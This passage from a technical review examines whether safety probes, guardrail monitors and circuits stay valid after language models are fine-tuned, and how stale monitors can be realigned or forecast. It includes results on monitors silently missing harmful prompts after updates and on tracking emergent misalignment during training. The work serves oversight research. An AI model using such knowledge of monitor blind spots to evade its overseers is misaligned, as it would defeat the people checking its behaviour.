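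These percentages are less precise than they look, because all 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight trained adapters, four for each model, and the same cells tended to fail with and without merging. The LoRA figure also averages over three kinds of training data, while the QLoRA adapter was trained only on refusal data, so QLoRA's higher failure rate could come from the data rather than the quantised starting point.

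### Evidence of drift and not erasure

A frozen probe can fail because the model no longer represents the property or because the representation has moved. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the fine-tuned models in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC, so the property was still linearly readable, but along a different direction. For example, if the frozen probe's AUC had fallen from 0.85 to 0.75, a new probe with that recovery would reach about 0.848.

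Duan's second test needed no labels:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the earlier and the fine-tuned model, and record both sets of activations.
2. Fit a matrix A that maps each fine-tuned activation x′ as closely as possible to its earlier counterpart x.
3. Feed Ax′ to the old probe, without changing the probe.

In the earlier example where fine-tuning rotated all the activations by 90 degrees, A would rotate them back. Fitting A doesn't use the labels, so it can't relearn the probe's task from them.

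Duan tried this on 216 cells, of which 111 needed repair, and it worked in all 111. The criterion was fairly lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or raised it above 0.70, but the typical result was much better than that. The personal-data probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and the map brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations, and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations, made the probes worse.

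These repairs show that the fine-tuned model still contains the information in a linear form, but not that it still uses the information in the same way. Duan didn't test whether a realigned direction can steer the model. The method also requires the earlier model's activations, so a developer has to keep the old weights or record the activations before the update.

### Anchored probes

It may also be possible to build probes that are less sensitive to drift from the start. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of example activations, called anchors:

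r(x) = [angle(x, a₁), angle(x, a₂), …, angle(x, a_k)].

They then train an ordinary probe on this list of angles. A "local" anchored probe uses the activations of one layer. A "global" one joins the activations of several layers into one long vector before measuring the angles.

They designed the method to move probes between unrelated models, whose activations can differ in length, but they also tested it on fine-tuning updates, following Duan's setup. They trained probes on XSTest for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table gives the range of average losses over the four updates to each model, two with LoRA and two with QLoRA.

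| Model | AUC lost by standard probes | AUC lost by local anchored probes | AUC lost by global anchored probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.080–0.098 | 0.040–0.074 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.048–0.081 | 0.065–0.130 | 0.001–0.012 |

The standard probes confirm Duan's main result, since quantisation alone lowered their scores by at most 0.003 on the 7B model and 0.036 on the 3B model. They don't confirm that QLoRA is especially harmful, because LoRA with the same refusal data did about as much damage as QLoRA on the 3B model and sometimes more on the 7B model.

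Preserved angles don't seem to explain the global probes' success. If fine-tuning rotated every prompt's activations in the same way, the angles between prompts and anchors would stay the same only if the anchors rotated too, and in the results above Bakker and Louizos kept the anchor activations from the earlier model. When they recomputed them with the fine-tuned model, the global probes did no better in most cases and clearly worse in some. Local probes also use angles, and they did worse than standard probes on the 7B model.

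The standard and local figures are averages over single-layer probes, while the angle-based probe uses a vector that covers six layers. Combining layers may therefore matter more than using angles, because a shift in one layer has less effect on the combined vector. A standard probe on the same six layers joined together would be a useful control.

### Why the refusal results seem to conflict

Du and colleagues found that refusal directions mostly fail to transfer from a base model to a post-trained one, while refusal-compliance was the most stable of Duan's four probes. The experiments cover different training steps. Du and colleagues studied post-training, when a model learns to refuse reliably. Duan started with chat models that already refused and trained them a little further.

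Du and colleagues used a direction to control whether the model refuses, whereas Duan used a probe to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. XSTest's labels describe the prompts, not the model's answers, so the "refusal-compliance" probe never has to predict whether the model refuses.

The second difference seems to matter more, because Tsatsos and Du both tested the step from Llama-3.1-8B to its instruct version. On the instruct model, the base model's harm probe had an AUC of 0.925, slightly higher than on the base model itself. Yet removing the base model's refusal direction lowered refusals only from 98 to 95 percent. The instruct model still separates harmful from harmless requests along much the same direction, but a different one controls its refusals. Galichin and colleagues' SAE experiment on Gemma 2 2B pointed the same way, since most of the latents that best separated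 harmful requests in the base model were not the ones that did so in the chat model. (The comparison on Llama isn't exact, because Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain prompts and Du and colleagues used single tokens in a chat format.)

Bakker and Louizos's results raise a separate doubt about the stability of Duan's refusal-compliance probe. Their standard probes on XSTest lost 0.05 to 0.10 after refusal training, while Duan reports median losses of 0.001 to 0.010 for this probe in the repair experiment. The refusal data differed, and only Qwen2.5-7B appears in both studies. Bakker and Louizos also report mean losses, which a few badly affected layers can raise without changing the median. Until someone explains the gap, it would be unwise to exempt refusal probes from rechecking.

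### Good rankings with a bad cut-off

A monitor in a running system needs a cut-off for flagging prompts as well as a good ranking of them. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's cut-off to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a public successor. Their 18 comparisons covered base-to-chat releases, new versions of chat models and single training steps.

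No probe's AUC changed by more than 0.006, and by Duan's criteria none was stale. But the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of the comparisons and fell by more than half in another. The largest increase was in Mistral-7B, from 1.0 to 15.1 percent between the base and instruct models. The opposite failure is more dangerous. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74 to 37 percent, while its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. (That release also changed how the model handles token positions, so the weights may not be the only cause.)

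In most of these failures, the scores simply shift and stretch. Shire and Kim took the harmless prompts' old scores, adjusted them to match the new average and standard deviation, and counted how many crossed the old cut-off. In 57 of 63 tests on updates to chat models and single training steps, this estimated the change in the share of prompts flagged to within a factor of 1.5. Adjusting only the average was that accurate in 46 tests.

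They also trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on the base Mistral-7B for 100 steps, some on general instructions and some on safety data. At the worst layer, the general adapter raised the flagged share to 1.4 times its target, and one of the safety adapters raised it to 10.5 times. At the layer they had chosen for the probe, that safety adapter moved the average harmless activation only about a quarter further than the general adapter did, but roughly 30 times as far along the probe's direction. Checking the rank of the update or the total drift would not have revealed this difference.

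Even these adapters didn't make the probes stale by Duan's criteria, although they had the same rank as Duan's. One likely reason is that Shire and Kim averaged the activations over all the tokens in a prompt, while Duan used the last token, where a chat model is about to answer and fine-tuning may change the activations more. Shire and Kim also trained on 3,200 prompts, compared with about 600 in Duan's benchmark, and chose a strong penalty on large weights. With a weaker penalty, the largest loss of AUC at any layer rose from 0.106 to 0.157.

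The cut-off is easy to reset. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and moved the cut-off so that it flagged 1 percent of them. In all nine comparisons where they tested this, it brought the flagged share back to within 2 percent of its target on average. Resetting the cut-off doesn't restore any lost separation between harmful and harmless prompts. On one dataset, the Mistral-7B probe caught 40 percent of harmful prompts before the update and 35 percent after the update and reset.

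A developer still has to reset a probe's cut-off after Duan's realignment. When Shire and Kim mapped the new activations back to the old ones, the ranking stayed good, but the flagged share often missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5. This happened in every comparison with an unrestricted linear map, and in a third to two-thirds of comparisons with a map that could only rotate the activations, depending on the kind of update.

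## Whether circuits stay the same after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually leaves a circuit in the same layers and keeps most of its attention heads. The connections between the heads seem to change more, although part of that difference comes from how researchers count the changes. In one set of tests, small circuits from base models recovered between a sixth and nearly all of a behaviour in the instruct versions, except for one that far exceeded the full behaviour.

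### Finding and testing a circuit

Path patching is a narrower form of activation patching. It replaces only the signal that one component sends to another, rather than a whole internal state. If this lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.60 to 0.45, for example, the connection matters for the behaviour.

A model can have hundreds of thousands of connections, so researchers often estimate these effects instead of patching each connection separately. Edge attribution patching runs the model on a normal and an altered input and scores each connection by

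(altered signal − normal signal) · gradient,

where the gradient is the rate at which the chosen output measure changes with the signal. If a connection carries 2 on the normal input and 5 on the altered one, and the gradient is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. The gradient can differ between the two inputs, so a common version of the method averages it over several points in between. The connections with the highest scores make up the circuit.

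Faithfulness is the share of a behaviour that the circuit recovers alone. To measure it, researchers replace the activations outside the circuit, either with their averages or with those from the altered input. In the simplest form, faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the whole model's. For other scores,

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with nothing kept) / (full score − score with nothing kept).

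With scores of 4, 1 and 5, this gives 3/4, or 0.75. A value above 1 means the circuit alone scores higher than the full model.

Researchers often compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. If two circuits have ten heads each and share eight, their overlap is 8/12, or about 0.67.

### The early case for reuse

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) made an early argument for reusing circuits. They studied entity tracking, where a model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then must name the contents of one box. In Llama-7B, a circuit of 72 attention heads did this as accurately as the whole model. Some heads gather information about the layout of the text, others find the position of the right object and pass it to the end of the prompt, and the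 rest fetch the object from that position.

Prakash and colleagues then ran the same 72 heads in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of Llama-7B's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
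| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored at most 1 percent. To find what had improved, the researchers copied activations from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B on the same prompts. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama-7B to the arithmetic models' accuracy. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the object's position also helped a lot.

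The old circuit accounts for less of the improvement than its faithfulness suggests. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised the whole model's accuracy by 16 points, but the old circuit's accuracy by only 6 or 7. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic-tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained nearly all of the old circuit. The additional heads performed the same functions as the old ones. The earlier explanation was still correct, but it left out more than half of the heads now involved.

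Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, also found that old mechanisms persist. They used small artificial models, some built by compiling a known program directly into transformer weights. In one task, a model that counts one letter learns to count another. If the second letter always appears three more times than the first in the training data, the model can keep its old count and add 3. Jain and colleagues call this kind of added step a "wrapper". Removing a few weights or neurons often brought back the original behaviour, as did brief training on the original task. They found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple stories, but wrappers may be less tidy in larger models.

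Preference training can change behaviour by routing around a component that it leaves in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied this in GPT-2 medium, an early language model with 24 layers. Each of its MLPs computes

σ(k₁·x)v₁ + σ(k₂·x)v₂ + …,

where σ is a nonlinear function and kᵢ controls how strongly the layer adds vᵢ to the residual stream. Some of the vᵢ make insults and swear words more likely. DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless text lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, yet these vectors and their kᵢ hardly changed. Instead, many small changes in earlier layers moved the residual stream away from the kᵢ, so the toxic vectors became less active.

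After DPO, a certain vector therefore still promoted insults, but the model no longer relied on it for these prompts. Looking only at the weight changes would also have been misleading, because most of the vectors in the earlier MLPs moved in the opposite direction to the shift they caused. This happened because inactive neurons in GPT-2 usually have slightly negative outputs, which reverse the direction of the vectors they multiply.

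### Where factual knowledge sits

The strongest evidence for stability concerns where the model holds information. Du and colleagues, whose work on truthfulness and refusal directions appears above, also used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They took pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the false statement, replaced one internal state with the corresponding state from the true statement, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". They repeated this at every layer and token to map where the relevant information is located.

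The maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version correlated at 0.98 or higher on seven sets of statements. The results for Mistral-7B-v0.3 were similar. The one clear exception was a supervised Mistral model on negated Spanish translations, where the correlation was −0.08. That model tended to call even false statements true, so patching in a true statement could not reveal much.

These correlations are high partly because of the method. Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero, which removes small differences. In the city statements, the words before the city are also identical, so patching them has no effect in either model. Individual points on the maps still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A map of layers and tokens also doesn't identify the heads that move information between them.

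Du and colleagues also patched states from one model into the other. Patching from base to instruct almost always worked, but patching from instruct to base often failed. The instruct model can apparently still use the base model's representations of facts, but it has also developed new ones that the base model can't use. A researcher who studies only the base model could miss these new representations.

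Prakash and colleagues successfully copied activations from fine-tuned models back into Llama-7B. They copied the outputs of selected heads from models trained on arithmetic, whereas Du and colleagues replaced whole internal states with those from general post-trained models. Either difference could explain why the results disagree.

### The same heads with different strengths

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compares heads and connections in the same models. The researchers gave base and instruct models prompts that contradict a known fact, such as a claim that a footballer plays basketball. "Context heads" favour the answer in the prompt, and "memory heads" favour the one the model learned in training. The table shows how often each model followed a short false claim, and how much the highest-scoring heads and connections overlap between the base and instruct versions.

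| Model | Followed the claim, base → instruct | Overlap, top 10 heads | Overlap, top 50 connections | Overlap, top 1,000 connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Behaviour changed a great deal, although most of the important heads stayed the same. The important heads also stayed in the upper half of the network, and their median position moved by at most two layers.

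The heads also kept their influence. Disabling the five strongest context heads reduced how often the models followed the false claim by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models and by 10 to 34 points in the instruct models. The drops were smaller in the instruct models mostly because their starting rates were lower. As a share of the starting rate, the drop was 46 percent in base Llama and 38 percent in its instruct version. For the two Gemma models, it was 95 and 92 percent. Disabling random heads from the same layers had almost no effect on average.

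Pandere and colleagues gave both versions the same plain text, without the chat template that instruct models normally receive. This isolates the effect of the weight changes, but the circuits could differ more in ordinary use.

Fine-tuning can also strengthen one part of a circuit and leave another almost unchanged. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines why models agree with a user's stated opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, instruction tuning barely changed the heads that retrieve the answer, but it strengthened the earlier heads that carry the opinion. The ten strongest of these in the instruct model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. This comparison exaggerates the increase because it uses the heads that were strongest after tuning. A line fitted across the early heads shows an increase of about a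 third.

Some circuits seem to share many attention heads only because the circuits are large. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. They report that supervised fine-tuning preserved about 52 percent of the heads in the original circuit and reinforcement learning about 68 percent. But the original circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads, and the new circuits had about 265 after supervised fine-tuning and 296 after reinforcement learning. Random sets of those sizes would contain, on average, 46 and 51 percent of the original heads. The supervised model's circuit therefore shared only slightly more heads with the original than a random set would, even though each circuit reproduced its own model's behaviour on the task.

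The advantage of reinforcement learning is also hard to interpret. According to the method section, Rojas Nunez and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the supervised model, so this second step would have had to bring back heads that supervised training had removed. They suggest that this can happen, but their search might instead find somewhat different heads each time. Repeating the search on the same model would help test this.

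### Changes in the connections

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that earlier work made circuits look too stable because it used general training data or tasks that models could already do. They fine-tuned models on arithmetic tasks that the models initially did badly. On one of these, number sequences, LoRA raised accuracy from 16 percent to as much as 93 percent. At several checkpoints, they extracted a circuit from the top 5 percent of connections. In three tasks on Pythia-1.4B, the proportion of connections that changed between checkpoints was two to three times the proportion of components that changed.

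Part of this gap follows from the definitions. A head stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its connections does. If fine-tuning replaces nine of a head's ten connections, the head still counts as preserved. So we would expect connections to look less stable than heads even if the scores changed at random.

The changes do seem to help identify which layers are good places for further learning. When Wang and colleagues gave a higher LoRA rank to the five layers where the most connections had changed, the model reached 82.7 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300, compared with 77.5 percent when they chose the five layers at random.

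Connection overlap also depends on the cut-off. In Pandere and colleagues' models, overlap was 0.67 for the top 10 connections in all three families, but between 0.35 and 0.47 for the top 1,000. The same models could therefore support a claim that the connections survived or that many of them changed.

The overlap between circuits in one unchanged model is a better baseline than chance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task, again using the top 5 percent of connections. The average overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the model, the task and the kind of variation. An overlap of 0.5 between a base and an instruct model is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning changed the circuit, since changing the prompt can also produce an overlap that low.

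### Running an old circuit in the new model

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) tested whether circuits from base models still work in their instruct versions, and vice versa. Overlap alone doesn't establish this. They studied anchoring, where an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls a model's numerical estimate towards it. The models answered 100 multiple-choice questions after a sentence containing a low or a high number. The score was the model's preference for the correct answer over the option that matched the irrelevant number.

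The effect stayed in roughly the same place, in the middle and later layers of both Qwen models and in earlier layers of both Llama models. The top 5 percent of connections overlapped by 0.47 to 0.49 between the base and instruct models, only slightly less than the 0.49 to 0.55 between the low-number and high-number circuits of a single model.

The next table gives the faithfulness of these 5 percent circuits. The last column uses the circuit from the other version of the model, so in the instruct rows it shows how well the base model's circuit transfers.

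| Model tested | Number in prompt | Own circuit | Own circuit for the opposite number | Other version's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | High | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | High | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
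| Llama-3.1-8B | High | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | High | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Random circuits scored about zero, so the transferred circuits always kept some of their function. But in Llama's instruct version, the base circuit recovered only 17 percent of the effect for low numbers and 57 percent for high ones. In Qwen's instruct version, the base circuit worked fairly well for high numbers but overshot the effect by 86 percent for low ones, which also fails to reproduce the model's behavior. The drop from 0.92 to 0.29 came from testing an instruct circuit in the base model, so it doesn't directly show whether earlier findings still hold after fine-tuning.

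Small circuits were unreliable even without fine-tuning. In Llama's instruct version, the circuit found for high numbers worked better on low numbers than the circuit found for low numbers did. Still, changing the model affected faithfulness more than changing the prompt did. The average distance from a perfect faithfulness of 1 was 0.18 with a model's own circuit, 0.29 with the same model's circuit for the opposite number, and 0.46 with the other version's circuit.

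Transfer looks much better when Owusu and colleagues average faithfulness over circuits of all sizes. Circuits from the other version score 0.90 to 0.99, close to the 0.92 to 0.97 for a model's own circuits. But about nine-tenths of that average comes from circuits with more than 10 percent of all connections, and the calculation counts any score above 1 as a perfect 1. A large circuit can transfer well because it contains many alternative routes, but it is much less useful as an explanation.

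Pandere and colleagues conclude that tools built on base models should transfer to instruct models because the same heads matter in both. That is reasonable for tools that act on whole heads, though the researchers didn't test a base circuit in an instruct model. Sharing the same heads doesn't imply that a sparse circuit, which is a short list of connections, will also transfer. Earlier findings are a good guide to which layers to examine and a fairly good guide to which heads matter, but researchers need to test a sparse circuit again before using it to explain the fine-tuned model.

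### Circuit change and the size of the update

Only Lee and colleagues report both how much the weights changed and what happened to the mechanism. Every parameter they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its value before fine-tuning, and the average norm difference was below 0.00001. They don't divide this difference by the norm of the weights, so it doesn't give the relative size of the update. Even so, their result is a clear case of a small update that left the components in place but changed whether the model used them.

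The size of the update is known for one other pair. Wang's 2026 comparison of released models put it at 0.6 or 1.6 percent for Mistral-7B-v0.3, where Du and colleagues' knowledge maps hardly changed. This is consistent with a small update leaving facts in the same location, but one pair can't show how large an update must be before the location changes.

The evidence on rank is indirect. In Prakash and colleagues' two arithmetic models, the old circuit had a faithfulness of 0.89 after LoRA and 0.88 after full fine-tuning on the same data, so limiting the rank did almost nothing to preserve it. Wang and colleagues also found similar patterns of circuit change with LoRA and full fine-tuning. They found that IA3, which only learns to rescale some activations, changed fewer components and connections. They attribute this to its smaller number of trainable parameters, but that number doesn't measure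 the size or rank of the update.

The distance between two models' outputs isn't a dependable measure of how much their circuits differ. In Rojas Nunez and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning changed the model's output probabilities more than supervised fine-tuning did, but the resulting circuit shared more attention heads with the original.

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing whether circuit change follows the size or effective rank of the update, because they extracted circuits repeatedly during training. Fewer components and connections changed at each successive checkpoint. But they didn't report the update's size or effective rank at those checkpoints, or try to predict the final circuit from the earlier weights, so their results can't answer the question.

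## Whether these measures can forecast what must be redone

No published study appears to test whether the size or rank of an update predicts which probes, SAEs or circuits will become outdated. The best available predictor for probes uses neither measure. It ranks probes by risk moderately well, but it fell short of its target on held-out models. For the related task of predicting misaligned behaviour, the total size of the update was a much worse predictor than measures of activation drift. Forecasts can't yet replace rechecking, but they can help researchers decide what to recheck first.

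### What a forecast has to do

A forecast must be available before anyone rechecks the finding, and it must take less work than the recheck. It would save more work for circuits and large SAEs than for probes, because scoring a thousand stored prompts with the fine-tuned model takes little compute.

It must also beat simple rules based on past averages, such as "LoRA updates usually damage personal-data probes". And it must work on updates and models that weren't used to build it, since those are the ones a developer would need it for.

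In Duan's benchmark, each update to a model affects 120 combinations of probe, layer and training sample. A forecast based only on the update's total size and average rank would be the same for all 120. But the LoRA updates that weakened most personal-data probes left most refusal-compliance probes almost unchanged. Measuring the update separately in each layer would help to distinguish between layers, but not between probes on the same layer.

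Update size could still help rank updates, since a larger update might raise the risk for every probe. Ranking the probes themselves requires information about what each one reads.

### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan trained models to predict how much each probe's AUC would change. Their inputs included the kind and purpose of the update, the layer, the probe's original AUC, the distance between the two classes' average activations, and the spread of the probe's scores. All of these are known before anyone runs the fine-tuned model. One input, "probe weight norm", is the norm of the probe's own weights, not of the update.

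Duan compared these predictors with eight lookup tables of past averages, such as the average change for each combination of update, layer and probe. The measure was the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes, which is 1 if their rankings match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Each test held out part of the data:

| Held out | Best lookup table | Best trained predictor | Difference |
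|---|---|---|---|
| One update at a time | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One type of probe at a time | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model at a time | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| One family of updates at a time | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

Duan had required an improvement of at least 0.05 in at least two of the four tests, and the predictors achieved it in three. They fell short in the test on unseen models, which matters most to a developer with a new model. The benchmark has only two models, so the predictors tested on one had been trained on data from only the other.

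The tests on unseen updates are probably easier than they look. Six of the twelve updates come from three LoRA adapters, each in a merged and an unmerged version, and the two versions damaged almost exactly the same probes. When Duan held out one version, the other stayed in the training data. Even when Duan held out the whole LoRA family, the merged versions stayed in, because merged LoRA counted as a separate family. A stricter test would hold out both versions together.

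Basic facts about the update, the layer and the probe gave a correlation of 0.669 on their own, and adding all the other measurements raised it only to 0.703. The average error was then 0.024 AUC, about half the 0.05 drop that Duan counted as large. That is accurate enough to rank probes roughly, but not to clear one whose predicted drop is near 0.05. Rechecking only the 30 percent of cells with the highest predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. Duan recommends the predictor for "triage, not certification".

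Duan didn't test whether adding the size or rank of the update would improve the predictions. Adding them could hardly have helped in the first test in the table, because all the cells in each held-out group come from the same kind of update. The update's size would have only two values, one for each model, so it couldn't rank the probes within either model.

Even a perfect forecast of AUC would miss probes whose cut-off no longer works, as happened in most of Shire and Kim's comparisons.

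### Update size compared with activation drift

The most direct test of update size as a predictor comes from *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which studies emergent misalignment in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fine-tuned with LoRA. The paper calls a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

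Their method reuses directions from the earlier model:

1. For each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, they wrote five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it.
2. They used these prompts to compute a difference-of-means direction for the trait.
3. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction.
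4. For each model, they trained a predictor of the misalignment rate from these seven numbers, using four fine-tuning datasets, and tested it on three others.

They trained similar predictors on other measures, including the Frobenius norm of the update. The test covered 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous:

| Input to the predictor | AUC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
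|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of the update | 0.760 | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Training loss | 0.763 | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the update in each layer | 0.937 | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Length of the average activation change | 0.959 | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Change along the seven trait directions | 0.989 | 1.8% | 2.0% |

Total update size predicted misalignment no better than training loss did. The size of the update in each layer predicted it much better, which is the best evidence so far that weight changes could be useful for forecasting. But these predictors were fitted using results that showed how misaligned each model became after fine-tuning with the same method on other data. A developer with a new model and one new update wouldn't have those results.

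A further experiment shows why the direction of drift matters. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. In the Llama model, safe training caused 72 percent as much drift along the trait directions as dangerous training did. But its predicted misalignment rate was only 21 percent as high, and the safely trained models gave almost no misaligned answers.

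The method mostly detects misalignment as it appears. In four of the 24 dangerous runs, the warning came before misalignment crossed the 6 percent threshold. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterwards in the other four. The method needs recalibration for new settings. The predictor missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied unchanged to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and still missed 16 percent of them after retraining on that model's own data. The method predicts behaviour and does not show whether a probe or SAE still works.

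Shire and Kim provide similar evidence about probes. They trained LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B for 25, 100 or 400 steps and measured how far the share of harmless prompts the probes flagged moved from its target. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the share was typically off by a factor of about 10 after 25 steps and about 4.6 after 100, averaged over layers. They don't report the size of the updates, but updates normally grow with training, as they did in Altaf's runs. If these did too, update size would have wrongly predicted a larger error after 100 steps than after 25.

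Activation drift did better within a dataset, because it also fell between 25 and 100 steps, from 51 to 22 units. It was less useful across datasets. Training for 25 steps on general instructions caused a drift of 29 units, more than training for 100 steps on the safety data did, but the share flagged was wrong by a factor of only about 1.6.

CKA was no more reliable. It was at least 0.993 in every layer between the 8-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, yet the share of harmless prompts flagged roughly tripled.

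Within a single training run, the amount of training may be a better guide. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested a frozen probe during reinforcement learning on code, and its score fell at every checkpoint, from 0.864 to 0.714. If a probe is getting worse during a run, a developer can reasonably expect the decline to continue, but Shire and Kim's results suggest that the number of steps is not a reliable way to compare separate runs.

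### Forecasts from the start of training

Another approach is to train the model very briefly and extrapolate. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) do this in *Beyond Static Interpretability* to predict which components will matter for a task after fine-tuning. They use the prediction to choose where to concentrate the training, but it could also show when an earlier circuit will no longer apply.

They start with a trial run on 1 percent of the training data, at 1 percent of the normal learning rate. This changes the weights from θ to θ + Δθ. They assume that full training would continue K times as far in the same direction. Let E(θ) be a component's attribution score, the estimated effect of patching it, and let S(θ) be the gradient of that score with respect to the weights. The forecast is

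E(θ + KΔθ) ≈ E(θ) + ½[S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ.

This multiplies the average of the gradients at the start and end of the path by the distance. For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ = 1, and the score is θ². If the trial run adds 0.01 and K is 100, the weight is projected to end at 2. The gradient is 2 at the start and 4 at the end, so the forecast is 1 + 3 × 1 = 4, which is correct if the weight reaches 2. But if training stops at 1.5, the true score is 2.25.

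Chen and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B with four simple tasks and compared the 50 most important components with those in the fully fine-tuned model. The table gives the percentage in common:

| Task | Earlier model | After trial run | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a word from a pattern earlier in the text | 22% | 18% | 28% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 18% | 22% | 36% |
| Naming the person who receives an object | 20% | 22% | 32% |
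| Completing a parameter name in code documentation | 24% | 22% | 28% |

The forecast was closest on every task, but it still missed about two-thirds of the components. The earlier model's 18 to 24 percent is well above chance, which is at most about 2.5 percent with more than 2,000 components, but a researcher who kept the old list would still have about 40 of the 50 wrong.

Circuits looked much more stable in the earlier comparisons of base and instruct models. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the task itself until it was always right. They also counted individual weight matrices instead of whole attention heads. Their results may therefore apply more to circuits for a newly trained skill than to circuits for skills the model already had.

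Several of the method's assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that training continues in a straight line from the trial run, although gradients change as the model learns. It also depends heavily on this extrapolation, since even for the highest-ranked components, the predicted change was at least ten times as large as the score in the earlier model. Trial runs on 10 percent of the data gave worse forecasts than runs on 1 percent, even though a longer run should better show where training is going.

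The choice of K is a more serious problem because it used information from the model the forecast was meant to predict. Chen and colleagues tried values from 0 to 100, compared the results with the fully fine-tuned model, and chose a range for each task that gave a high overlap. They then averaged the forecast over ten values in that range. They did find a pattern that could replace the comparison with the fine-tuned model. Values between 10 and 80 worked for tasks the model could barely do before training, while tasks it already did fairly well needed values below 10. Someone would have to fix such a rule in advance and test it on new tasks.

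It's also unclear how high the overlap could be. Two full training runs with different random seeds might not share all of their top 50 components, and Chen and colleagues don't report that comparison. If two such runs shared only 40 percent, a forecast that reached 32 percent would be quite good. Repeating the experiment also requires keeping the weights in fp32, because the trial run's learning rate is 0.0000001 and bf16 would round away almost all of its changes.

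Nadaf tried to forecast emergent misalignment from the first training step alone. For each group of test questions, Nadaf measured a margin M, the average log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. The first step of the Adam optimiser moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the training loss L. The forecast is therefore

R = ∇M · u, where u = −sign(∇L).

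A positive R means that the first step makes misaligned answers more likely. Across 75 groups of questions, R correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change in the margin over up to 375 training steps.

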